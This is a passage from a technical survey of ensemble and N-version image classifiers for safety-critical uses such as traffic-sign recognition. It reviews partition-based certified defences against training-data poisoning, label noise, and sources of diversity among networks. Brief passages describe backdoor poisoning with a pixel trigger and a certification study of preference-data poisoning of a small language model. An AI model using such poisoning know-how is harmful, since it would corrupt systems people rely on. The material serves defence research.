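Adding networks gave more protection on the digits, because digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On the other two datasets, adding networks reduced both accuracy and protection. With 100 networks, each had about nine pictures of each traffic sign to learn from.

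The CIFAR-10 figures also show that separate data does not make failures independent. If 50 networks with an accuracy of 56.4 percent failed independently, more than half of them would be right on about 78 percent of pictures. The vote should be right even more often, because the right category needs only more votes than any other. It was right on 70.2 percent, although no two networks shared a training picture.

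Levine and Feizi's second method avoids most of the loss in accuracy when only the labels are in doubt. One network first learns general visual features from all the pictures without their labels. Each of the k classifiers then builds on those features, using only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers reached 89.0 percent accuracy, and half of the test pictures were safe against 392 wrong labels. On GTSRB, 400 classifiers reached 95.8 percent, and half of the test pictures were safe against 176 wrong labels. But all the classifiers depend on the same features, so a fault in the pictures or in the network that extracts the features can affect every classifier.

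Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much accuracy is lost with smaller numbers of versions. They used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories from ImageNet. A single network trained on all of them was right 52.5 percent of the time. A vote among three networks, each trained on a third of the data, was right 35.9 percent of the time, and a vote among sixteen was right 18.3 percent of the time. One network trained on a third of the data reached 32.9 percent alone, so voting recovered only three of the roughly twenty percentage points lost by splitting the data. The three networks also had narrower layers than the single one, to save computation, but this explains little of the loss, because an even narrower network trained on all the data reached 50.7 percent.

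Before choosing how many parts to divide the training data into, a developer can train one network on a small fraction of the data and measure its accuracy. Wang and Feizi recommend this test because, when the networks' combined vote is accurate, it is seldom much more accurate than the individual networks. The data can be divided into more parts for a task with few categories and plenty of examples than for one with a thousand similar categories.

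In practice, a vote can also tolerate far more bad examples than the bound guarantees. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor, a mark that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer. They added a one-pixel black mark to 1,281 training pictures and changed their labels to one category. A single network then gave that category for 67 percent of marked test pictures, compared with 15 percent for a vote among three networks and 2 percent for a vote among seven. The guarantee for three networks covers at most one bad example. Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to the number of bad examples each network sees. A network needs enough marked pictures to learn such a faint mark, and a third of 1,281 was often too few.

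This protection disappears when each part contains enough marked pictures. With three times as many, the attack on three networks succeeded 75 percent of the time. With a larger mark, 16 pixels on each side, 128 marked pictures were enough for the attack to succeed 91 percent of the time against three networks and 84 percent against sixteen.

### Later certificates

Several methods improve on the bound of DPA. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several networks. Each network still trains on 1/k of the data, but there are d times as many networks, and each example reaches d of them. Networks share examples, as in bagging, but the bound improves because it is known exactly which networks share each one. If some of those networks already vote for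 the runner-up, a bad example cannot add their votes to its total again, so the worst case is milder. The method raised the share of test pictures with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 4.8 percentage points at the same accuracy.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) instead changes the vote by adding a second round, in which every network chooses between the two leading categories. This raises the bound for both earlier methods. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning may be close to the best possible defence. If the conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as possible, no method can tolerate more than a constant multiple of the bad examples that partitioning tolerates.

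DPA assumes that a single wrong label can always change a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by calculating how many wrong labels it takes for each network and each category. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would alter the result with the fewest wrong labels. In one CIFAR-10 test, ten networks withstood 219 wrong labels for half of the pictures they classified correctly, while 1,000 networks withstood 173. On the digits, 12 networks withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood only 82.

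In several of their tests, a single network trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than any partitioned ensemble of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, the single network kept some guarantees up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2 percent of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi could guarantee nothing beyond 500. Splitting the data keeps a bad label away from most networks, but it also leaves each network with fewer correct examples to outweigh a bad label. The main results are exact only for networks with infinitely wide layers, whose training has a simple mathematical description, and they cover wrong labels rather than planted pictures. For ordinary networks, it is still not known how much of partitioning's protection a robust training method could provide on its own.

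Other papers apply partitioning to new kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the bound to networks of linked items, where training examples depend on one another. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) divided a dataset of human preferences between answers among 20 copies of a small language model, which then voted on each word or part of a word. An attack on 10 percent of the data was meant to make the answers mention a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. It succeeded 9 to 36 percent of the time against a single model and less than 2 percent of the time against the 20 copies at the same setting for randomness.

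All these methods spread the bad examples evenly. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether that is best. They estimate how likely each example is to have been tampered with and use the estimate to decide which version receives it. They report better protection with a moderate number of versions, provided the training set is robust enough. They tested simple classifiers on tabular data with two categories, so the result may not carry over to networks that process images.

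### Separate labels and altered pictures

Each version can be trained on all the pictures but with its own set of labels. A developer could pay three people to label the whole collection separately, then train one version on each person's labels. One person's mistake would then affect only one version. This requires three times as much labelling, and it works well only if the people make different mistakes.

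*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three sets of labels for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with each picture labeled by three different paid workers. In each set, 17 to 18 percent of the labels were wrong. At least one of the three labels was wrong on 40.21 percent of the pictures, so all three were right on 59.79 percent. The three labels matched on 60.27 percent, so on 0.48 percent, about 240 pictures, all three workers chose the same wrong label. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.55 percent of pictures but would hardly ever choose the same wrong label.

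The published rates also imply that at least two labels were wrong on between 9 and 12 percent of the pictures. This is higher than the 8.3 percent expected if the errors were independent, because blurred or ambiguous pictures mislead several people at once, much as hard inputs cause several programs to fail in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Three versions trained on separate labels would still do better than three versions sharing one set, in which 18 percent of the labels are wrong for all three.

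The developer could instead merge the labels by majority vote and train every version on the result. In CIFAR-10 this reduces the wrong labels to 9 percent, but every version is then trained on the same remaining mistakes. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that keeping three labels per picture separate tended to give better accuracy than merging them. Merging worked better when each picture had about 50 labels and fewer of the labels were wrong. These tests trained a single network on all the separate labels, so they don't directly measure the benefit of training one version per labeller.

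Having separate teams collect the pictures varies the data more, because one team may photograph signs in snow when another does not. The teams may still share instructions, a list of categories and a climate. Augmentation is a cheaper substitute, in which a program rotates, crops or recolours the training pictures. *Varied Image Data Augmentation Methods for Building Ensemble* proposes new ways to alter pictures for ensembles of image classifiers.

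Even when each version's data is augmented differently, all versions share the original pictures and labels, so a wrong label affects every one of them. Augmentation can add artificial snow or glare to one version's data, but only if the developer thinks of it. It can also introduce faults. Mirroring turns a left-curve sign into a right-curve sign, which is a good reason to leave it out for traffic signs, as Levine and Feizi did. Applying a questionable alteration to only one version limits any damage to that version.

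### Seven networks on the same faulty data

Even when every version is trained on the same wrong labels, a majority vote can sometimes correct the resulting errors. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues injected faults into MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB by changing labels at random, repeating examples or removing them. They then trained seven networks with different architectures on the same faulty data. The table compares the majority vote with the best of the seven networks in each case.

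| Fault | MNIST: vote / best network | CIFAR-10: vote / best network | GTSRB: vote / best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% / 99.0% | 90.3% / 92.8% | 92.4% / 94.7% |
| 30% repeated | 98.8% / 99.0% | 86.9% / 84.6% | 92.0% / 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 98.7% / 97.1% | 82.0% / 79.4% | 88.3% / 86.4% |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.6% / 95.3% | 79.9% / 72.7% | 91.6% / 89.0% |

The networks' vote was always less accurate than the best single network on clean data, but always more accurate, by up to seven points, when labels were changed or examples were removed. A designer could not easily have picked the best network in advance, because the most accurate networks on clean data were not always the most resilient.

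The vote could correct so many errors partly because the wrong labels were random. If 30 percent of the traffic signs get a random wrong label, 70 percent of the signs showing 80 still have the right one, and each of the 42 wrong categories gets less than 1 percent. The networks can still learn the correct rule from this data, and they make different errors. In one example, half of the labels were wrong and four of the seven networks misread a sign showing 70, but each gave a different wrong answer, which a voter could have detected.

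Chan and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers lost through the damage, and found that the ensemble almost always lost a smaller share than any member. This comparison is biased toward the ensemble because they counted different pictures. For a single network they counted all test pictures it had classified correctly before the damage, but for the ensemble they counted only those that all seven networks had classified correctly, which are easier. The accuracies in the table do not have this bias.

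*The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of coping with faulty training data. Ensembles worked best overall, ahead of label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of each label.

### Searching for a resilient ensemble

The choice of networks to combine makes a large difference. In *D-semble*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) trained all 35 possible groups of three from seven architectures on damaged CIFAR-10 data. The gap between the best and worst groups was 16 percentage points with 10 percent of labels wrong, and it grew to 47 points as the damage increased. The paper's program, also called D-semble, searches for a good group.

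D-semble's pool contains each of the seven architectures in three forms: one trained on the full data, one trained on a bagged sample, and a snapshot, which is a copy saved partway through a training run. That makes 21 candidates and more than 1,300 possible groups of three. D-semble searches these groups with a genetic algorithm. It starts with some groups, swaps members between them, replaces a few members at random and repairs any group that no longer has three. It then scores the groups, drops the weakest and repeats. The score combines accuracy at several levels of damage with diversity. Diversity is the average of the disagreement measure and an index of how widely the networks' answers spread over the categories.

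Chan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a set of chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They damaged 10 to 50 percent of the training data. This time the wrong labels followed the confusions they found in the real data. At 30 percent damage, almost as many cat pictures in CIFAR-10 were labeled "dog" as "cat". This is a harder test for a vote than random labels, because the mistakes push all the networks toward the same wrong answers.

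Groups with different architectures did best overall, but bagged groups and snapshots beat them in a number of cases, mainly on the X-rays and at 50 percent damage. However, the comparison favours different architectures, because Chan and colleagues compared the best of 35 such groups with the best of 7 bagged groups and the best of 7 snapshot groups. If the source of diversity made no difference, the best of the 49 groups would still be one of those 35 groups 71 percent of the time. The larger pool is a substantial advantage because the gap between good and bad groups is wide.

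Wins by bagged or snapshot groups are more informative than the overall ranking, because those groups came from a pool one fifth the size. Comparing typical groups, or the best of seven from each source, would be fairer. In his 2026 thesis, *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan still finds ensembles of different architectures especially resilient. The thesis also covers ReMlX, a method for reducing wrong votes once the system is running.

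Diversity also helped to predict how accurate a group would be under heavier damage. Across CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a group's diversity at 10 percent damage accounted for 74 percent of the variation in accuracy at 50 percent damage (R² = 0.74), while its accuracy at 10 percent damage accounted for only 39 percent. Mixing the two data sets may have inflated the first figure. The groups D-semble found for traffic signs were more diverse on average than those for CIFAR-10, so differences between the tasks could be mistaken for an effect of diversity.

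The 2021 study seems to contradict this result because it made a different comparison. Chan and colleagues followed the same seven networks as the damage increased, and the networks' answers became more varied as their accuracy fell, since networks that fail more often also disagree more. In 2025 they compared different groups at the same level of damage. High disagreement can therefore be a reason to choose one group over another, even though rising disagreement within a group can mean that its networks are failing more often.

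On average, the groups that D-semble found were 9 percent more resilient than the best bagged group, 28 percent more than a random group and 32 percent more than the best single network. The search took 1.5 times as long as the search for a bagged group and 7 times as long as finding the best single network. The lead over the next best group on each dataset was smaller. It was 6 percent over bagging on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, and 4 percent over a group of the individually most resilient networks on the traffic signs.

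The gain over bagging has the same weakness as the comparison of 35 groups with 7. The seven bagged groups are part of D-semble's own pool, so a thorough search of that pool should find something at least as good. The 9 percent gain shows that a wider choice helps, but it is little evidence of whether diversity itself makes a group resilient. When Chan and colleagues removed diversity from the score and selected on accuracy alone, the search reached a similar accuracy but took 1.4 times as long.

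## Varying the parameters: starting weights, settings and training runs

Splitting the training data usually makes each version less accurate. A developer can avoid this loss by training every version on all the data, with the same architecture, and changing only the training run. Each extra run takes only computer time. The versions still share every fault in the data, so they mainly protect against hardware faults and against mistakes that only some of the versions learn.

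In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two networks that differ only in random choices fail together, on average, at least as often as two networks that failed independently would. Experiments are needed to measure how much more often.

### What changes from run to run

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far a network's scores are from the correct labels. It starts from random weights because two units in a layer that started with the same weights on all their connections would compute the same number, receive the same adjustments and remain identical. A random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, determines the starting weights, so changing the seed produces a different network.

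The seed usually also sets the order of the training pictures. The training algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of perhaps 128 pictures, so a different order leads to different adjustments. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the starting weights and the order separately. Both changes made the networks' answers differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The order had more effect at a high learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Even with the same starting weights and the same batches, two runs on a graphics processor did not give exactly the same answers, while runs on Google's TPU chips always did.

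Dropout is another source of randomness. It switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. If the developer leaves dropout on after training, a single network gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same picture.

A developer can also vary the learning rate, the batch size or the rule for ending training, but some settings work better than others. In *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019) kept the batch size the same for all versions because they thought it would be unnatural to give some of them a worse value.

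Saving snapshots of a network during training gives several versions from one run. Under an ordinary schedule the learning rate falls steadily, and copies saved late in the run are nearly identical. Under a cyclic schedule the rate falls until the weights settle, and a copy is saved. The rate then rises sharply, so that large adjustments move the weights elsewhere before they settle again. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) describes an early snapshot method, Fast Committee Learning, which performed less well than separately trained networks but took less time to train.

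The methods differ in cost. The table shows what a developer needs for five versions.

| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights to store | Outputs to compute per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Snapshots | 1, with five cycles | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout left on | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Snapshots and dropout therefore reduce the computation needed for training, but none of the methods reduces the computation needed to run the system in the car. Separate training runs can take place at the same time on different machines, whereas the cycles of a single run must follow one another. With dropout, all five outputs come from the same stored weights, so one flipped bit can affect all of them.

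Another way to save computation is to train one network for a while and then continue from it in several separate runs. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that suggests the runs must split very early for this to be useful. If they split after a certain point near the beginning of training and differ only in how the training images are ordered and altered, the weights of two resulting networks can be mixed in any proportion and the loss stays low. Networks trained from different seeds reliably end up in separate regions of weight space, and mixing their weights gives a high loss.

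### Different weights with the same failures

Two networks can have very different weights and still behave identically. Take a network with two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output. Its output is

v₁·g(w₁·x) + v₂·g(w₂·x),

where x is the input, w₁ and w₂ are the weights leading into the two units, g is the fixed function that each unit applies, and v₁ and v₂ are the weights leading out. Now swap w₁ with w₂ and v₁ with v₂. The stored weights have changed, but the output is the same sum with its terms in the opposite order. A layer of ten hidden units allows 3,628,800 such arrangements, all of which give the same output for every picture.

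A developer could store three rearranged copies of the sign classifier, with different numbers in almost every memory position, and all three would misread the same signs. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore no evidence that the networks fail on different inputs. Sharkey and Sharkey count two networks as having no diversity if they fail on the same test inputs, even if their weights differ and one took longer to train.

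Two networks can be equally accurate and still behave differently. Fort and colleagues connected two separately trained networks by a curved path of intermediate weights. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the answers to individual pictures changed. To find out whether two versions fail on different inputs, a developer has to run both on the same test set and compare their answers.

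### Separate starts and samples around one solution

Fort and colleagues made this comparison to explain why groups of networks that differ only in their random seeds work so well. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 percent, and repeated some of the tests with larger networks and datasets, including ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they measured the angle between their weights and the share of test pictures they classified differently.

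Copies saved during one ordinary run had similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from separate starts had weights almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed on many more pictures. The angle alone would prove little, since rearranging hidden units can also produce a large one.

The researchers then tried four ways of getting new networks from a trained one that needed less computation than training again. They moved its weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew new weights from either of two statistical models of the last steps of training. Most of the resulting networks gave much the same answers as the original, and those that disagreed with it more were less accurate. At similar accuracy, networks trained from different starting weights disagreed more than any of these samples, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

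Fort and colleagues explain the result with a landscape in which each possible set of weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill from a random starting point, and the landscape has many valleys. Networks trained from different starting points end up in different valleys and learn different rules, while small changes to a trained network leave it in the same valley.

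The difference was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained only on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, so no answer could be right. They measured how much the scores of five networks varied using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the scores are identical. It was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.153 for copies from one run, 0.155 for random changes of direction, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two statistical models. A voter that uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore get a much stronger signal from separate starts.

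These comparisons are all with samples around one solution, which is a low standard. Fort and colleagues also calculated how often two networks would disagree if their answers were unrelated apart from their accuracy. For accuracies a and b and C categories, the expected share of disagreements is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

Two networks disagree on a picture when only one gets it right or when both get it wrong in different ways. If their errors were independent, two networks that are each right 90 percent of the time on ten categories would disagree on 18.9 percent of pictures. Networks trained from separate starts disagreed less often than this, so changing the seed produces real differences but doesn't make the networks independent.

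A cyclic learning rate gives results between those of ordinary snapshots and separate starts. Fort and colleagues tested such a method, which also adds random noise to the adjustments, by training a network for three cycles of 50 passes through the data. Versions from different cycles were fairly diverse, but separately started networks were more diverse on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Snapshots can still be worth including as candidates, since they beat groups of different architectures in some of the D-semble tests.

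### What retraining adds to a vote

Proenza and colleagues measured how much a majority vote gains from retraining. They trained a six-layer network repeatedly on the MNIST digits, choosing the pictures in each batch at random, and combined the trained versions in groups of three. In one set of tests every version trained on all 60,000 pictures, and in another each trained on a random 20,000. The table gives the average number of failures on 10,000 test digits. The last column shows the expected result of the vote if the three versions failed independently, calculated from the failure rate of a single network.

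| Training pictures per version | Single network | Vote among three | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 74 | 66 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 125 | 105 | 5 |

When all versions were trained on the full data, voting removed only about a tenth of the failures. It would have removed nearly all of them if the versions had failed independently. Some of the 66 may be three-way disagreements, as in Machida's count. When the versions were trained on different samples of the data, voting removed about a sixth of the failures, but a single network trained on all the data still did better than that vote.

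The best individual network misread 61 digits, five fewer than the average vote. Proenza and colleagues therefore see voting mainly as a way to get better-than-average results when nobody knows how to make a training run turn out well. They add that the versions can tolerate hardware faults if each runs on its own computer.

### Partridge's ranking

Researchers had compared starting weights with other sources of diversity two decades earlier. Partridge (1996), in *Network Generalization Differences Quantified*, developed statistical measures of how differently networks behave on new inputs, and used them to compare the effect of the starting weights with that of the number of hidden units. Brown and colleagues summarise the ranking that emerged from his experiments, some of which used artificial datasets of more than 150,000 examples:

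1. the type of network
2. the training data
3. the number of hidden units
4. the starting weights

Partridge compared two types of network, multilayer perceptrons, whose units compute weighted sums, and radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to a stored point. Brown and colleagues doubt that the low ranking of network size is reliable, because he varied the number of hidden units only from 8 to 12, on a single dataset. Including networks of 10 and 1,000 hidden units might have changed the ranking.

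Network type's high ranking should also be interpreted with caution, because one type can differ from another by being less accurate. In Partridge and Yates's letter recognition experiment, about half of the candidates were radial basis function networks, but the group selected for having few failures in common included only one, and it was the least accurate network in the group.

Sharkey and Sharkey also found that changing the data had more effect than changing the starting weights. They compared networks that diagnosed engine faults from pressure readings. With the same data and nine different sets of starting weights, the correlations between the networks' failures ranged from 0.927 to 0.990 and averaged 0.96. With nine training sets that shared no examples, they ranged from 0.173 to 0.902 and averaged 0.54. Different starting weights therefore produced almost no useful diversity, and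 even with separate data the failures were far from independent. The networks were right on about 98 percent of 314 test examples, so each correlation depends on only a few failures.

Sharkey and Sharkey argued that a set of training data usually leads to one rule, whatever the starting weights. This is plausible for a small network on a simple task, but it does not hold for the networks that Fort and colleagues trained on photographs. Large modern networks have enough weights to fit the same data in many ways, so the starting weights have more influence on which rule they learn. Varying the starting weights may also work better in practice than varying the training data, because large networks lose accuracy when each is trained on less data, as they did with bagging.

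Random starting weights give no control over where a network will fail, so *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (Partridge and Yates, 1996) emphasizes training more networks than the system needs and selecting a group from them. Some of the group's apparent diversity may be due to chance, so the developer should then check the group on new test data.

### Negative correlation learning

Instead of leaving diversity to chance, a developer can train the versions together and build a preference for differences into the loss. The idea is easiest to explain for networks that output a number, such as the distance to a sign in metres. Suppose the true distance d is 10, and networks A, B and C output 9, 10 and 14. The output of the group is their average f̄, which is 11. For any such group,

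(f̄ − d)² = average of (fᵢ − d)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where fᵢ is the output of network i. In the example, the average squared error of the members is (1 + 0 + 16)/3 = 5.67. The other average, called the ambiguity, measures how widely the outputs spread, and is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of the group. More spread therefore helps if the members' own errors stay the same, but Brown and colleagues point out that they usually grow with it.

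Negative correlation learning trains all the networks in parallel and gives network i the loss

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − d)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄)·Σ(fⱼ − f̄),

where the sum covers all the other networks. The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty that is high if the network errs to the same side of the average as the rest. Because the deviations of all the networks from their average add up to zero, the penalty equals −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². The loss therefore falls as the network's output moves away from the group average. The setting λ controls the strength of this effect, and λ = 0 gives ordinary separate training.

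In the version that Brown and colleagues describe, each training step moves a network's output in the direction opposite to

(fᵢ − d) − 2λ·((M − 1)/M)·(fᵢ − f̄),

where M is the number of networks. With λ = 0, training raises the output of A from 9 towards the true value of 10. With three networks and λ = 0.75, the expression simplifies to f̄ − d, which is 1 for every network. Training then lowers all three outputs, even that of A, which was already too low. This makes A worse but brings the group's average closer to 10.

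Brown and colleagues report that the method consistently did better than simple ensembles in several studies. It does not apply directly to a vote, because "stop" and "give way" have no average, but later researchers adapted it to classifiers whose scores the system averages.

### Learner collusion

At λ = 0.75 in the example, training responds only to the error of the group's output, which is what the system uses. This is called joint training. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared it with separate training on ImageNet, using eight architectures and groups of three to ten networks. Separate training was more accurate for all eight architectures, by 4 to 14 percentage points. A group of five copies of ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, was right 68.1 percent of the time after separate training and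 62.7 percent after joint training. According to the paper, an earlier study reported excellent results from joint training, but other researchers later discovered that its program had trained the networks separately.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to what they call learner collusion, in which joint training produces useless diversity. Suppose A, B and C all correctly output 10. If training shifts A up to 13 and B down to 7, the average is still 10, but the ambiguity rises from 0 to 6, even though the networks contain no new information about the distance. The shifts cancel on the training data but not reliably on new data, so the group performs worse on new inputs than its training results suggest.

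Such shifts are a particular problem for fault tolerance because they cancel only while every network is working. If A breaks and the system removes it, the average of B and C is 8.5. If each network had been accurate alone, B and C would still average 10. A high diversity score would not reveal this problem, so a developer who trains versions together should test each one alone and also test the group with each member missing.

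### When forced disagreement does harm

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues make a broader case against forcing networks to differ. They trained nearly 600 groups of classifiers using four methods that can increase or decrease the differences between members' scores. Encouraging differences improved groups of small networks, such as ResNet-8, but made groups of larger ones, such as ResNet-18, consistently worse. Discouraging differences did groups of large networks little harm and sometimes helped. This may be why negative correlation learning did well in its early tests, which used small networks.

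Abe and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to predictions that are already right. Suppose every network gives the correct sign a score of 0.98. No score can rise by more than 0.02, so the networks can differ substantially only if some of them lower their score for the correct sign. Most of a large, accurate network's predictions are like this, so encouraging differences worsens the correct predictions more than it can improve the few wrong ones.

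Abe and colleagues also examined diversity that does not make the individual networks worse. From 304 separately trained networks they formed more than 1,000 groups, some with one architecture and others with several. Mixed groups did slightly better than uniform ones, but using stronger networks improved the results far more, even though stronger networks differed less from one another. They conclude that the best way to improve such a group is to use better members and accept less diversity.

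That advice is about average performance. A designer of a safety system might accept a slightly higher average loss to have fewer inputs that every version gets wrong, and comparing averages cannot show whether forced disagreement would achieve this. Forced disagreement could also make the system less tolerant of hardware faults, since lower scores for the correct answer leave less margin before a fault changes the output.

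A milder form of joint training may still be useful. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* tested a loss that combines the group's loss with the average loss of its members, so each network must also be accurate on its own. A balanced combination produced groups that handled damaged pictures better, such as those with water drops or lines across them.

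## Varying the classifier and the input it receives

Developers can make versions differ more than new starting weights would by changing the classifier itself or altering the picture it receives. These changes can affect which pictures a version gets wrong, but they don't correct wrong labels in the training data or add kinds of pictures it lacks.

### Why another classifier fails on other pictures

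Many rules can fit the same training set, and a learning method's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some of them over others. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position, so it favours rules made of local patterns and recognises a pattern about equally well wherever it appears. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel and no information about which pixels are neighbours. It would therefore learn just as well if the pixels of every picture were scrambled in the same way, while a CNN would do much worse. A random forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and calculates how relevant each patch is to every other, so it can combine information from opposite corners from its first layer.

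*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* shows how much the architecture can matter. The study tested networks on ImageNet photographs with lines drawn across them, a kind of damage absent from their training data. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Clean pictures | Pictures with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
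| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 26 | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | convolutional | 83 | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin tiny | transformer | 28 | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| DeiT base | transformer | 87 | 83.3% | 64.1% |

ResNeXt-101 has three times as many weights as Swin tiny and was slightly more accurate on clean pictures, but it was less accurate on damaged ones. All six transformers in the test handled the lines better than any of the other networks. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. The figures don't show whether two networks failed on the same pictures.

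Classifiers that use different learning methods can also run on different software libraries. In the digit experiment with a CNN, a random forest and an SVM, Machida built the CNN with Keras and the other two with scikit-learn. A bug in Keras would have affected only the CNN, but it could affect all three classifiers if they were all networks running on Keras.

### Three networks on the same digits

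Machida also compared three neural network architectures on the same 10,000 test digits. The CNN from the earlier experiment, which has one convolutional layer, misread 109 digits. The dense network, which has two fully connected layers and no filters, misread 155. The expanded network, which adds another convolutional layer and another fully connected layer to the CNN, misread 89.

Error coverage rose to 0.9971, with only 29 digits defeating all three networks. A system that always picked a correct answer when there was one would remove two thirds of the failures of the best network, the expanded one. A majority vote would fail on 90 digits, one more than the expanded network did. This figure follows from the networks' 353 total failures, which fell on 234 different digits. The difference, 119, counts each digit that exactly two networks misread once and each digit that all three misread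 twice. Subtracting the 29 digits that all three misread leaves the 90 that at least two misread. If the networks had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about four digits.

The vote corrected 26 digits on which only the expanded network failed, but on 27 others the CNN and the dense network were both wrong and outvoted the expanded network. This result is still much better than that of the vote with the forest and the SVM, which failed on 84 more digits than its best member. The three networks were closer in accuracy, and each pair shared at most 56 failures.

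The same architectures did less well on the Belgian traffic signs. The CNN misclassified 130 of 2,520 signs, the dense network 247 and the expanded network 157. Coverage rose from 0.9484 for the CNN alone to 0.9746 for all three together, but the published figures imply that a majority vote would have failed 149 times, more often than the CNN alone.

The dense network was the weakest of the three on both data sets, but its usefulness varied between categories. It misread every handwritten zero that either of the other networks misread, so it could not correct any of those failures. On the traffic signs, it was the only network to read all 45 stop signs correctly. The CNN misread three and the expanded network four, including two that both misread, so a majority vote would have misread those two. The numbers are too small to recommend the dense network for stop signs, but the variation between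 categories is a good reason for designers to count failures separately for the most dangerous ones.

### What a weaker member costs

In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida combined a vision transformer, ViT, with convolutional networks. As with the CNN, the forest and the SVM, voting did little to help a much better member. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. On CIFAR-10, ViT alone was right 98.69 percent of the time, compared with 96.74 percent for BiT and 97.21 percent for ResNet, its partners in the best group of three. Afrin and Machida give this group a reliability of 0.9867, almost the same as ViT's, but that figure leaves out the pictures on which the three networks gave three different answers and the system gave none. The following table shows their results recalculated as shares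 of all test pictures. The group of four adds another convolutional network, DenseNet, and needs three matching answers.

| Data set | System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT alone | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three networks | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four networks | 97.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT alone | 91.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three networks | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
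| CIFAR-100 | Four networks | 85.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the group of three gave about as many wrong answers as ViT alone and slightly fewer right ones. On CIFAR-100, the groups gave fewer wrong answers, but only by leaving some pictures unanswered. For a fair comparison, ViT alone should also leave unanswered the 4 or 11 percent of pictures on which its scores are least certain.

Voting helped more with CaiT, a weaker transformer whose CIFAR-10 accuracy of 97.71 percent was closer to that of its partners. Together, CaiT, BiT and ResNet classified 97.9 percent of images correctly and 1.7 percent incorrectly, whereas CaiT alone misclassified 2.3 percent. ViT alone was still better than this group. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may share faults from it despite their different architectures.

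*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reported a similar result with three convolutional networks on German traffic signs. AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 were 94.17, 97.37 and 98.13 percent accurate. Their majority vote was 97.88 percent accurate, less than EfficientNetB0 alone. When all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of them, which probably lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat. Averaging the three networks' scores gave 98.32 percent accuracy. The average accounts for each network's confidence, so two low-confidence networks do not automatically outweigh a high-confidence one.

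The pattern was similar for confusions that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. EfficientNetB0 and the majority vote each resulted in 17 of these mistakes on about 6,300 signs, and averaging the scores resulted in 14.

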